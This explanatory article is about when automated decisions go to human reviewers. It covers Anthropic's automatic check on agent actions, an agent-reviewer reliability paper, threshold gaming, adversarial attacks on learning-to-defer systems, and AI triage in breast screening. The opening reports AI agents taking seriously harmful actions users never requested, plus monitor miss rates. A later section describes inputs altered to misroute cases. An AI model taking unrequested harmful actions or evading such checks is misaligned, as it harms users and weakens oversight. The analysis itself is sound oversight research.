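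The automatic check also did better in ordinary use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

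### Testing the agent and the reviewer together

An organisation also needs to know whether an agent and its reviewers are reliable enough as a team. *READY or Not*, a September 2026 paper from the company Scale AI, calculates this as

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Here c is coverage, a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the cases sent to them. The method searches for the lowest-cost threshold that meets a reliability target. If every review costs the same, that is the threshold with the fewest reviews.

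The researchers tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. In one audit, the agent had to determine whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each audit, the agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard, answer "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and state its confidence. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, an agent needed a combined reliability of at least 76%, after allowing a margin for chance.

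| Agent | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Combined reliability | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The paper measures review effort as the share of cases reviewed and doesn't convert it to money. If each review took 15 minutes, 1,000 audits would need 74 hours of review with Sonnet 5 and 98 with GPT-5.4.

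GLM-5.2 failed because its result was too close to the target to rule out luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold based on them met the target unless every case went to a person.

The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, rather than having clinicians review the cases. This assumption also meant that no agent could reach a combined reliability above 90%. When they lowered it to 80%, the average review load across all agents and targets rose from 53% to 76%. They also calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be on the cases they received for each agent to pass, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. An organisation could check its own staff against these minimums, preferably on deferred cases, since those tend to be harder than average.

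An agent can also reach the right answer through a faulty process. About 22% of the runs had a serious fault in how the agent carried out the audit. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, Sonnet 5 needed review on 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 46.9%, which cut Sonnet 5's advantage by nearly half.

In all these tests, review came after the agent had finished. This works for an audit, because a clinician can correct the answer before anyone acts on it, but review would come too late for an agent that sends emails as it works. Stopping an agent partway through is also harder to test, because each intervention changes the steps that follow. Researchers have to run or simulate the agent again for every rule they try, instead of reusing saved runs. The paper leaves large tests of this kind to future work.

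### Fewer requests or fewer missed harms

Suppose the user with 40 prompts a day sees only the actions that an automatic check has flagged. Anthropic's check runs a quick, cautious filter, then takes a slower second look at whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. With the second look, the check wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. If those rates held for this user's prompts, 500 working days would look like this.

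| What the user sees | Requests | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions the user never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 20,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Actions flagged by the quick filter | about 1,730 | 37 | 3 |
| Actions flagged by both stages | about 110 | 33 | 7 |

With both stages, a user who spent ten minutes on each request would need only 19 hours, compared with 167 hours to spend 30 seconds on every prompt. Nearly three in ten requests would be for a harmful action, so the user would have good reason to read them. A user who caught 90% of those would stop 30 harmful actions. A user who saw every prompt would stop 5 if they performed like Anthropic's testers, but 36 if they caught 90%. The check would therefore help people who approve by habit, but let more harmful actions through for the few who don't.

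How much the seven unseen actions matter depends on what they are. Using the quick filter alone would show the user four more of them, but it would also add about 1,600 requests, or more than three hours of reading for each of the four. That much reading is easily worth it to protect a customer database, but not a temporary file. By the same expected-loss reasoning that applies to claims, the quick filter alone suits irreversible actions with high stakes, and both stages suit the rest. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

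## How do people who want to avoid review respond to a threshold?

In the claims example so far, nobody has tried to avoid the reviewers. Suppose that 50 of the 170 wrong decisions in the lowest band are payments on false claims, and that the people who file those claims learn how to get a score above 0.90. The software then pays the claims without review.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to reviewers | 500 | 450 |
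| Errors that reviewers find | 170 | 120 |
| Errors that no one reviews | 130 | 180 |
| Selective risk | 1.4% | 1.9% |

A manager who watched only the review queue would see fewer claims and fewer errors, and might conclude that the software had improved. Unlike the electric-bike errors, which missed review by accident, these errors come from people deliberately avoiding review, and those people may adjust their claims again if the insurer moves the threshold.

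Economists call an abrupt change in treatment at one point a notch. If an insurer sends a claim that scores 0.89 to a human reviewer but not one that scores 0.91, a small change to the claim is enough to escape review. People whose claims score just below the threshold gain the most for the least effort. They don't need to know exactly where it is, because anyone who deals with the insurer often will notice which claims it pays immediately.

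### The $10,000 cash rule

US banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) puts its 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. Financial institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in the ten years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's database.

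The duty to report falls on the bank. A customer who split a large deposit into smaller ones gave the bank nothing to report and arguably broke no rule, so the threshold mainly caught people who weren't trying to avoid it. In 1986, Congress made the splitting itself a crime, known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who causes a bank not to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

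The crime of structuring depends on the person's purpose, so someone can commit it even with legally obtained money. A shop that deposits $9,000 because it took in $9,000 that day has done nothing wrong. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew that structuring was illegal. Congress then amended the law, which now prohibits structuring done to evade the report, according to the law firm Klasing & Associates.

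Banks also have to add up linked payments. Under the rules in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners, all of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank. If the bank knows that several payments in one business day are by or for the same person, it must treat them as a single transaction. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* (2012) gives the example of someone who makes two deposits totaling $11,000 in a day, including $5,000 into a personal account. The bank must file a report if it knows the same person made both deposits.

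Linking payments that someone has split to stay below a reporting threshold can be difficult. Some banks told GAO that the rules for doing this were unclear, and some police agencies said that large combined reports about unrelated people were no use to them. Banks must still report suspicious activity below the threshold, so repeated deposits just under it can attract attention instead of avoiding it.

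### Measuring the cluster below a line

Banks rarely share transaction data with researchers, so it is hard to measure how many cash deposits cluster below $10,000. Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, studied cryptocurrency exchanges instead. Under international standards, exchanges should check the identity of customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Some countries apply that threshold, while others require checks on every customer.

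Nershi counted trades in narrow bands of value over about two months in 2020 and fitted a smooth curve to the counts in bands away from the threshold. In five of six comparisons, exchanges that used the threshold had clearly more trades just below it than the curve predicted. Exchanges that screened everyone and exchanges with no screening rules had no such excess. When the British Virgin Islands introduced the threshold, the share of trades just below it rose on exchanges there but not on unregulated ones.

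Nershi describes the excess as two to eight times the expected number of trades, but the paper's formula divides the excess by the average count in a single band, and the range below the threshold contains about ten bands. That range therefore seems to have had roughly 20% to 80% more trades than expected. The data also can't show why people stayed below the threshold, and some may only have wanted privacy.

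### Companies that stayed small to avoid audits

Tax records give a clearer measure of how people respond to the chance of review. DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari (2025) used the tax returns and audit records of US companies in *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds*. In 2004 and 2005, the IRS was 13.7 percentage points more likely to audit a company with just over $10 million in assets than one with just under. Companies near the threshold responded by reporting about $0.5 million less in assets, or about 5%.

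Companies above $10 million also had to file a new disclosure form from 2004, so either the form or the audits could have caused the clustering below that line. Two results point to audits. When the form was extended in 2006 to another type of company, which the IRS rarely audited, those companies did not cluster below the line. Among the original group, the clustering disappeared in 2009 and 2010, when the gap in audit rates between companies above and below the line had shrunk to about 4 percentage points but the form was still compulsory.

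The companies below the threshold don't seem to have been hiding anything, since their effective tax rates were much the same as those of companies above it. An audit is expensive even for an honest company, and DeBacker and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold cost about $5,670 on average in staff time and extra tax. They also found some evidence that companies actually held fewer assets rather than misreporting them. A review threshold can therefore change what honest people do, so an organisation shouldn't treat every case just below it as suspect.

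### Filling the queue

Someone who can't keep a case from being sent to review might try to overload the reviewers with other cases. Suppose a group sends the insurer 400 harmless claims a day that all score low enough to be deferred. The software now defers 900 claims a day, and the team can review only 525. If reviewers pick claims at random and the software's decision stands for the rest, they will see about 99 of the 170 errors and miss the other 71.

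The insurer could instead hold every deferred claim until someone reviews it. The flood would then let no extra errors through, but the backlog would grow by 375 claims a day and honest customers would wait longer and longer.

Extra cases from people with honest complaints have the same effect on the queue. In November 2026, TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported that UK public bodies were struggling with complaints that had grown in number and length, and that many public servants blamed AI chatbots.

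Complaints have increased, but the cause is less certain. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about English councils, received 27,625 in 2025–26, up 33% in a year. In *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*, the ombudsman attributes the rise to a growing gap between what residents expect and what they receive, and doesn't mention AI. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen UK complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend, but calls the evidence for AI's role "circumstantial and anecdotal". None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed AI's role.

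Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose by 54% in 2025, to nearly 3,500, and the office said chatbots were sending more people to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. The office opened only 19% more inquiries, which could mean that the extra complaints were weaker or that the staff couldn't take on more.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or another reputable source blamed AI for a surge in demand. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, but a few were organised campaigns, such as mass requests for government records. The paper includes only cases where someone had already blamed AI, so it can't show that AI was the cause. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

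AI is probably adding to the strain, but deliberate flooding looks rare. Some of the new complainants may have already had good grounds but lacked the time or skill to write a complaint. An organisation that treats the whole increase as an attack would shut them out again.

### How much random review would deter cheating?

Random review is hard to avoid because nothing a person does to a case changes its chance of selection. Suppose a false claim gains someone 1,000 if it escapes and costs them 9,000 if a reviewer catches it. With a chance p of review, the expected gain is

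(1 − p) × 1,000 − p × 9,000 = 1,000 − 10,000p.

The expected gain from a false claim is zero when the chance of review, p, is 10%, so a higher chance makes cheating unprofitable on average. In general, the chance has to exceed the gain from an undetected false claim divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught. If reviewers recognise only half of the false claims they see, the insurer has to review 20% of claims to get the same effect.

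Economists call this an inspection game because the insurer also has to choose how often to review. Suppose a review costs 50 and catching a false claim saves 1,000. Random reviews pay for themselves only while more than 5% of claims are false, which is Chow's rule again. If nobody cheats, the insurer has reason to stop reviewing, and then cheating pays. In theory, the two sides settle where the insurer reviews 10% of claims and 5% are false. A bigger penalty would reduce the number of reviews at that point but not the share of false claims.

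The insurer can do better by committing to review slightly more than 10% of claims whatever the reviewers find. Cheating would then never be worthwhile, but the insurer would have to keep funding reviews that found almost nothing, and such reviews are easy to cut.

The insurer also doesn't have the staff to check enough claims. The team's 25 spare reviews a day cover only 0.26% of the 9,500 claims the software keeps. At that rate, to deter false claims, the loss from being caught would have to be about 380 times the gain, or 380,000 for a false claim worth 1,000. No insurer could fairly impose that penalty, especially since reviewers sometimes make mistakes. Reviewing 10% of the claims would take 950 reviews a day and at least 27 more reviewers.

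Random review would probably miss even a repeat offender. If 25 reviews were spread across all 9,500 claims, someone who made 100 false claims would have only a 23% chance of facing even one review. Concentrating the reviews on the kinds of claims worth faking helps much more. If only 250 of the 9,500 claims are of those kinds, 25 random reviews among them would cover 10%.

### Attacks on learning to defer

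A system that has learned where to send each case gives attackers another target. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) showed that tiny changes to an input can send a case to the wrong decision-maker, whether software or a person. An attacker could also steer cases to a chosen expert, to overload that expert or because the expert is a partner paid per case.

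One defence trains the deferral rule against the most damaging small change to each training case. As training approaches its best possible result, the rule's performance under such changes is guaranteed to approach its best possible level too. This guarantee covers only changes below a fixed size, such as slight alterations to a photograph's pixels, and does not extend to a forged invoice or an invented accident.

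| Accuracy on an image task | Ordinary system | Defended system |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Attack that misdirects cases | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Attack that steers cases to a weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The experts in this test were simulated. The defence lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when nobody was attacking, although in a test on house prices it did not measurably lower it. Based on the image results, the defence would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 15% of cases were under the first kind of attack, or 10% under the second. It could still be worthwhile below those levels if errors in the attacked cases did the most harm.

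### Comparing the defences

Changing the threshold makes it harder to stay just above it. If the insurer picked a new threshold between 0.85 and 0.95 each day, a claim designed to score 0.91 would sometimes go to a reviewer, but one designed to score 0.99 never would. It is better to lower the chance of review gradually as confidence rises, so that a small change in a claim's score has only a small effect on its chance of review. The tax evidence supports this, since companies stopped clustering when the jump in audit rates became small. The drawback is that reviewers spend some of their time on claims that are less likely to be wrong.

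Grouping linked cases is the most direct way to counter splitting, and it adds few reviews because several claims become one case. The insurer could add up a policyholder's claims before applying any limit on the amount. But grouping depends on identifying people reliably, and it can wrongly link strangers, such as two families who have lived at the same address.

Limits on submissions work against flooding but do little about a single well-disguised case. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had added fees, caps or similar obstacles in 17% of the cases they studied. These are quick to introduce, but they tend to deter poorer people and those less used to computers. A cap on each person's submissions is fairer than a fee, but it doesn't help when the extra complaints come from different people or when each one is longer, as with some letters to a German court that ran to more than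 4,000 pages.

UK law already lets public bodies refuse requests for information that cost too much to answer or are vexatious or repeated. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that, under the official guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how someone produced it. That seems right, because chatbots can also help people write good requests.

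*Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the UK charity mySociety, argues that an institution that can't answer everyone should openly choose which requests to answer, using criteria that suit its purpose, instead of relying on hidden obstacles. The British Academy, for example, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a cut-off. mySociety also publishes the answers to information requests made through its website, so other people don't need to ask again.

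### Should the threshold be secret?

The $10,000 threshold has to be public, because it would be unfair to punish people for evading a rule they couldn't know about. A threshold that only decides which cases to check doesn't have to be public, and banks usually keep theirs confidential. Publishing the insurer's threshold of 0.90 would help someone design a false claim but do little for an honest customer.

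A threshold may not stay secret, however, because staff can leak it and people can infer it from results. DeBacker and colleagues were the first to document the jump in audit rates at $10 million, and the IRS staff they spoke to weren't sure why it had existed. Companies had still responded to it within two years, perhaps because the IRS publishes audit rates by company size every year. Secrecy also favours those who deal with a system often, since a garage that handles hundreds of claims can learn where the threshold is and a customer with one claim can't.

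The insurer could reasonably keep exact scores secret while telling customers what information it uses, that a person may check any claim, and how to challenge a decision. It can be completely open about random review, because knowing that one claim in ten is randomly sent to a person doesn't help anyone avoid review, and random review deters people only if they know about it.

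## What happened when breast screening sent fewer scans to two readers?

Breast screening offers the best measurements of what happens when people review fewer cases. Nobody being screened gains by avoiding review, and the programmes later learn about many of their mistakes. Doctors call a breast cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a clear mammogram but before the next screening is due. Cancer registries record these cases, so researchers can count cancers that no reader flagged. The insurer has no such record for the 9,500 claims a day that its software decides.

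Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can measure what the second reader adds. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, the first reader alone caught 63.7% of the cancers diagnosed within two years, while two readers with a process for settling disagreements caught 73.9%.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. If software could identify which scans need a second reader, radiologists could skip most second readings.

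### How the MASAI trial chose one reader or two

Lång's team tested this in the MASAI trial, randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, Transpara, a commercial product, helped with the reading.

1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
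3. The radiologists saw the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious spots after first looking without them.
4. If a scan was in the riskiest 1% or so, the radiologists had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the software had made an obvious mistake.

At least one radiologist read each scan, as with triage devices, so the software never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. If the software failed to produce a score, the scan went through standard double reading.

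An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the scores separated the scans.

| Score | Readers | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Second readers saw only 7% of the scans, but those scans contained 85% of the cancers found. The table can't show how many cancers the single readers missed, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers.

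### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the two-year follow-up.

| | With AI, one or two readers | Without AI, two readers |
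|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, almost the same as the 44.3% in the interim analysis. These totals include readings at consensus meetings, where two radiologists settle difficult cases.

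The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be due to chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that skipping most second readings did no great harm when radiologists used this software, but not that the new procedure prevents interval cancers.

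The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, though chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis.

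*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the biggest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive-looking, which rose from 67 to 100. The number of tumours larger than 2 cm hardly changed (44 with AI, 48 without). If the software helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at later screenings.

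The trial hasn't measured deaths from breast cancer. Lång told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is a very good substitute measure. However, that rate didn't clearly change in the trial.

In the comparison group, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is the practice in this part of Sweden. A programme whose two readers work independently might lose more by dropping one of them.

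### Routing the scans and marking them

MASAI changed several things at once. Sending fewer scans to a second reader accounts for the saving in work, but it is unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found. Radiologists probably found more cancers because they saw the scores and marks, or because they were instructed to recall women with the highest scores. The trial can't separate these effects, because each group had either both the routing and the marks or neither.

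In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, software replaced one of two readers, and the radiologists didn't see its results. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* that one radiologist with the software found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, an increase of only 4%. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, single readers found 13.8% more cancers with software support than without it.

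*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a study of AI support in Germany's screening programme, where two radiologists read each scan. According to Sossavi and colleagues, detection was 17.6% higher with AI and the recall rate was unchanged. PRAIM wasn't randomised, so the women screened with and without AI may have differed in other ways.

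The larger gains came in studies where radiologists saw the software's findings, which fits the idea that the marks and scores matter most, but the studies also differed in software and country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, calculates an average increase of 13% across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advises against using that figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

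Software support can also make readers miss more cancers. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues where half the women had cancer, radiologists with AI missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had missed without it.

Lång's team deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. Radiologists didn't automatically recall women with high scores. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the highest-risk group, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. It is harder to tell whether they looked less carefully at low-scoring scans.

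### Letting the software decide when it is certain

A Dutch team examined what would happen if radiologists did not read some of the scans at all. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the study, in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues used 41,469 past mammograms from Utrecht. They chose their thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

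The software estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the scan. Otherwise, the software decides alone, clearing the woman if the probability is below a cut-off and recalling her if it is above.

The uncertainty measure that the team chose is the entropy of the average cancer score for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question where p is the probability of "yes", entropy is

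−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 10% and 0.08 when p is 1%, so it ranks cases by how close p is to 50%, much as an ordinary confidence score would. Here, though, p comes from one region of the scan rather than from the software's overall score, which Verboom says is often overconfident.

| | Two radiologists | Software alone when certain |
|---|---|---|
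| Scans that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 scans | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The software was much better at telling cancer from healthy tissue when its predictions were certain. Given a random pair of scans, one with cancer and one without, it would score the scan with cancer higher 96% of the time among certain scans and 87% among uncertain ones. It would have wrongly cleared one woman whose cancer the original screening had found. The first radiologist had also seen nothing wrong on her scan, but the second had flagged it.

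The uncertain scans are probably harder for radiologists too. The software was more often uncertain about scans of younger women with dense breasts. In MASAI's standard group, radiologists caught 60% of cancers in extremely dense breasts (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), compared with 73.8% of cancers overall. Removing the certain scans also wouldn't make cancer more common in the radiologists' queue. The cancer rate was 8.6 per 1,000 among the uncertain scans and 9.8 among the certain ones, because the certain group included the obvious cancers as well as the obviously healthy scans.

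Like the CoDoC study, this one reused old readings, so it can't show how well radiologists would read scans if the easy ones were removed. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, that the saving may also differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each scan.

The software would have made 19% of the recall decisions with no radiologist involved. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their scan, and suggests having radiologists check the software's recalls. That would add little work, since those recalls amount to about 4 or 5 in every 1,000 scans. Checking the scans that the software clears would undo most of the reduction in workload.

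In 2025 the European Society of Breast Imaging recommended treating AI as an aid that radiologists may overrule, and said that any programme introducing it must monitor the results (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*).

### How many cancers would a cut-off exclude?

In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (2019), Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues simulated a simpler rule, in which the software clears every scan that scores below a cut-off. Clearing scans that scored 1 to 5 reduced the reading workload by 47%, but those scans included 7% of the cancers. Clearing only scans that scored 1 or 2 reduced the workload by 17%, and those scans included 1% of the cancers.

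Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have a cancer that screening could find.

| Scores that the software clears | Scans that nobody reads | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 17,000 | 6 |
| 1–5 | 47,000 | 42 |

The first 17,000 scans contain about one cancer for every 2,800, and the next 30,000 contain one for every 830. Each further reduction in reading therefore means more missed cancers, so a programme has to decide how many extra readings it would do to find one more cancer.

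The simulation probably overstates the loss. About a quarter of its scans showed cancer, and doctors had found some of those cancers in other ways, such as by feeling a lump. Radiologists wouldn't necessarily have seen them on the mammogram.

Later software did better on ordinary screening data. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* applied a newer system to 122,969 Norwegian scans. Clearing scans that scored 1 to 5 halved the reading workload and lowered the detection rate only from 0.61% to 0.60% of women screened. Clearing all scans that scored below 10 lowered the rate to 0.53%, missing about one in eight of the cancers originally detected.

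Part of the apparent improvement comes from which cancers the researchers counted. In a sample of 1,254 cancers in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI gave scores of 1 to 5 to only 1.6% of the cancers found at screening but to 24% of the interval cancers. The share across both groups was 7%, the same as in the 2019 simulation. Two radiologists had already missed or dismissed these interval cancers, so clearing the scans automatically wouldn't have left those women worse off, but it would remove the chance of a more careful reader finding the cancers.

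The newest software may find more cancers than a single radiologist, but it may also recall more women. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a UK study from March 2026, software found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first reader found 7.54. The software would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. Per 1,000 women, that is nearly two more cancers found and about ten more recalls.

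Sossavi and colleagues combined 13 studies with just over a million scans. Where software chose which scans needed fewer readers or none, detection was about the same as with conventional reading, recalls were 11% lower, and most studies cut first readings by 44–70%. Detection was similar partly because the researchers set their thresholds to preserve it. Only two studies were prospective, and six counted only the cancers found at screening, so those six couldn't measure how many cancers screening missed.

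### Do fewer readings save as much time?

Halving the number of readings would save only a small share of radiologists' working time, because reading a mammogram is quick. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, studied all 16 breast centres in Norway, where the median reading takes 25 seconds. Even allowing a minute for each, they found that screen reading takes up 9% of the radiologists' working time. Replacing one of the two readers with software would cut that to 4.5%.

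Extra recalls can cancel this saving. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each woman recalled. Norway screened about 247,000 women in 2024, so dropping one reading per woman would save about 4,100 hours. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%, the roughly 4,100 extra recalls would use up all of that time.

At a minute per reading, MASAI's 48,444 fewer readings saved about 800 hours, while its 83 extra recalls took about 83 hours. The true saving is probably smaller, because most of the skipped readings were of low-risk scans, which may take less time than average to read.

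When software replaces one of two readers, settling its disagreements with the remaining radiologist can take more time than the replacement saves. In an Australian simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, the replacement raised the share of scans needing a further decision by 15 percentage points. Hovda estimates that Norwegian consensus meetings take about 12 minutes of radiologists' time per scan. On those figures, replacing one reader for 100,000 scans would save about 1,700 hours of reading and add about 3,100 hours of meetings. In ScreenTrustCAD, however, where radiologists dealt with the disagreements as they arose, the number of such cases fell by 21%.

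Software can also make each reading faster. Sossavi and colleagues report that reading time in PRAIM fell from 67 seconds to 39. Whether this is an improvement depends on what radiologists leave out when they read faster.

### Fields where the misses stay hidden

MASAI's results apply most directly to organisations where two people already check every case. They suggest that software can choose which cases need the second check, at least when it also helps the first reviewer. They don't show that an insurer can safely let software decide 95% of claims alone, since a radiologist read every woman's scan in MASAI. The approach in Verboom's study is closer to the insurer's, but nobody has yet tested it on women as they come in for screening.

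Agreement between two reviewers can be a misleading substitute for the right answers when an organisation never learns them. In MASAI's standard group, two radiologists together missed about a quarter of the cancers found within two years. Treating their joint decision as correct would have hidden all these misses and made some of the extra cancers that software found look like false alarms.

The insurer could do its own follow-up by having experts investigate a random sample of claims in depth, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose the insurer changes its threshold and the error rate among the claims its software keeps rises by a fifth, from 1.4% to about 1.6%. To have a good chance of detecting that rise, the insurer would have to check about 31,000 claims from before the change and as many from after it. With 25 spare reviews a day, that would take about 2,500 working days, or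 roughly ten years.
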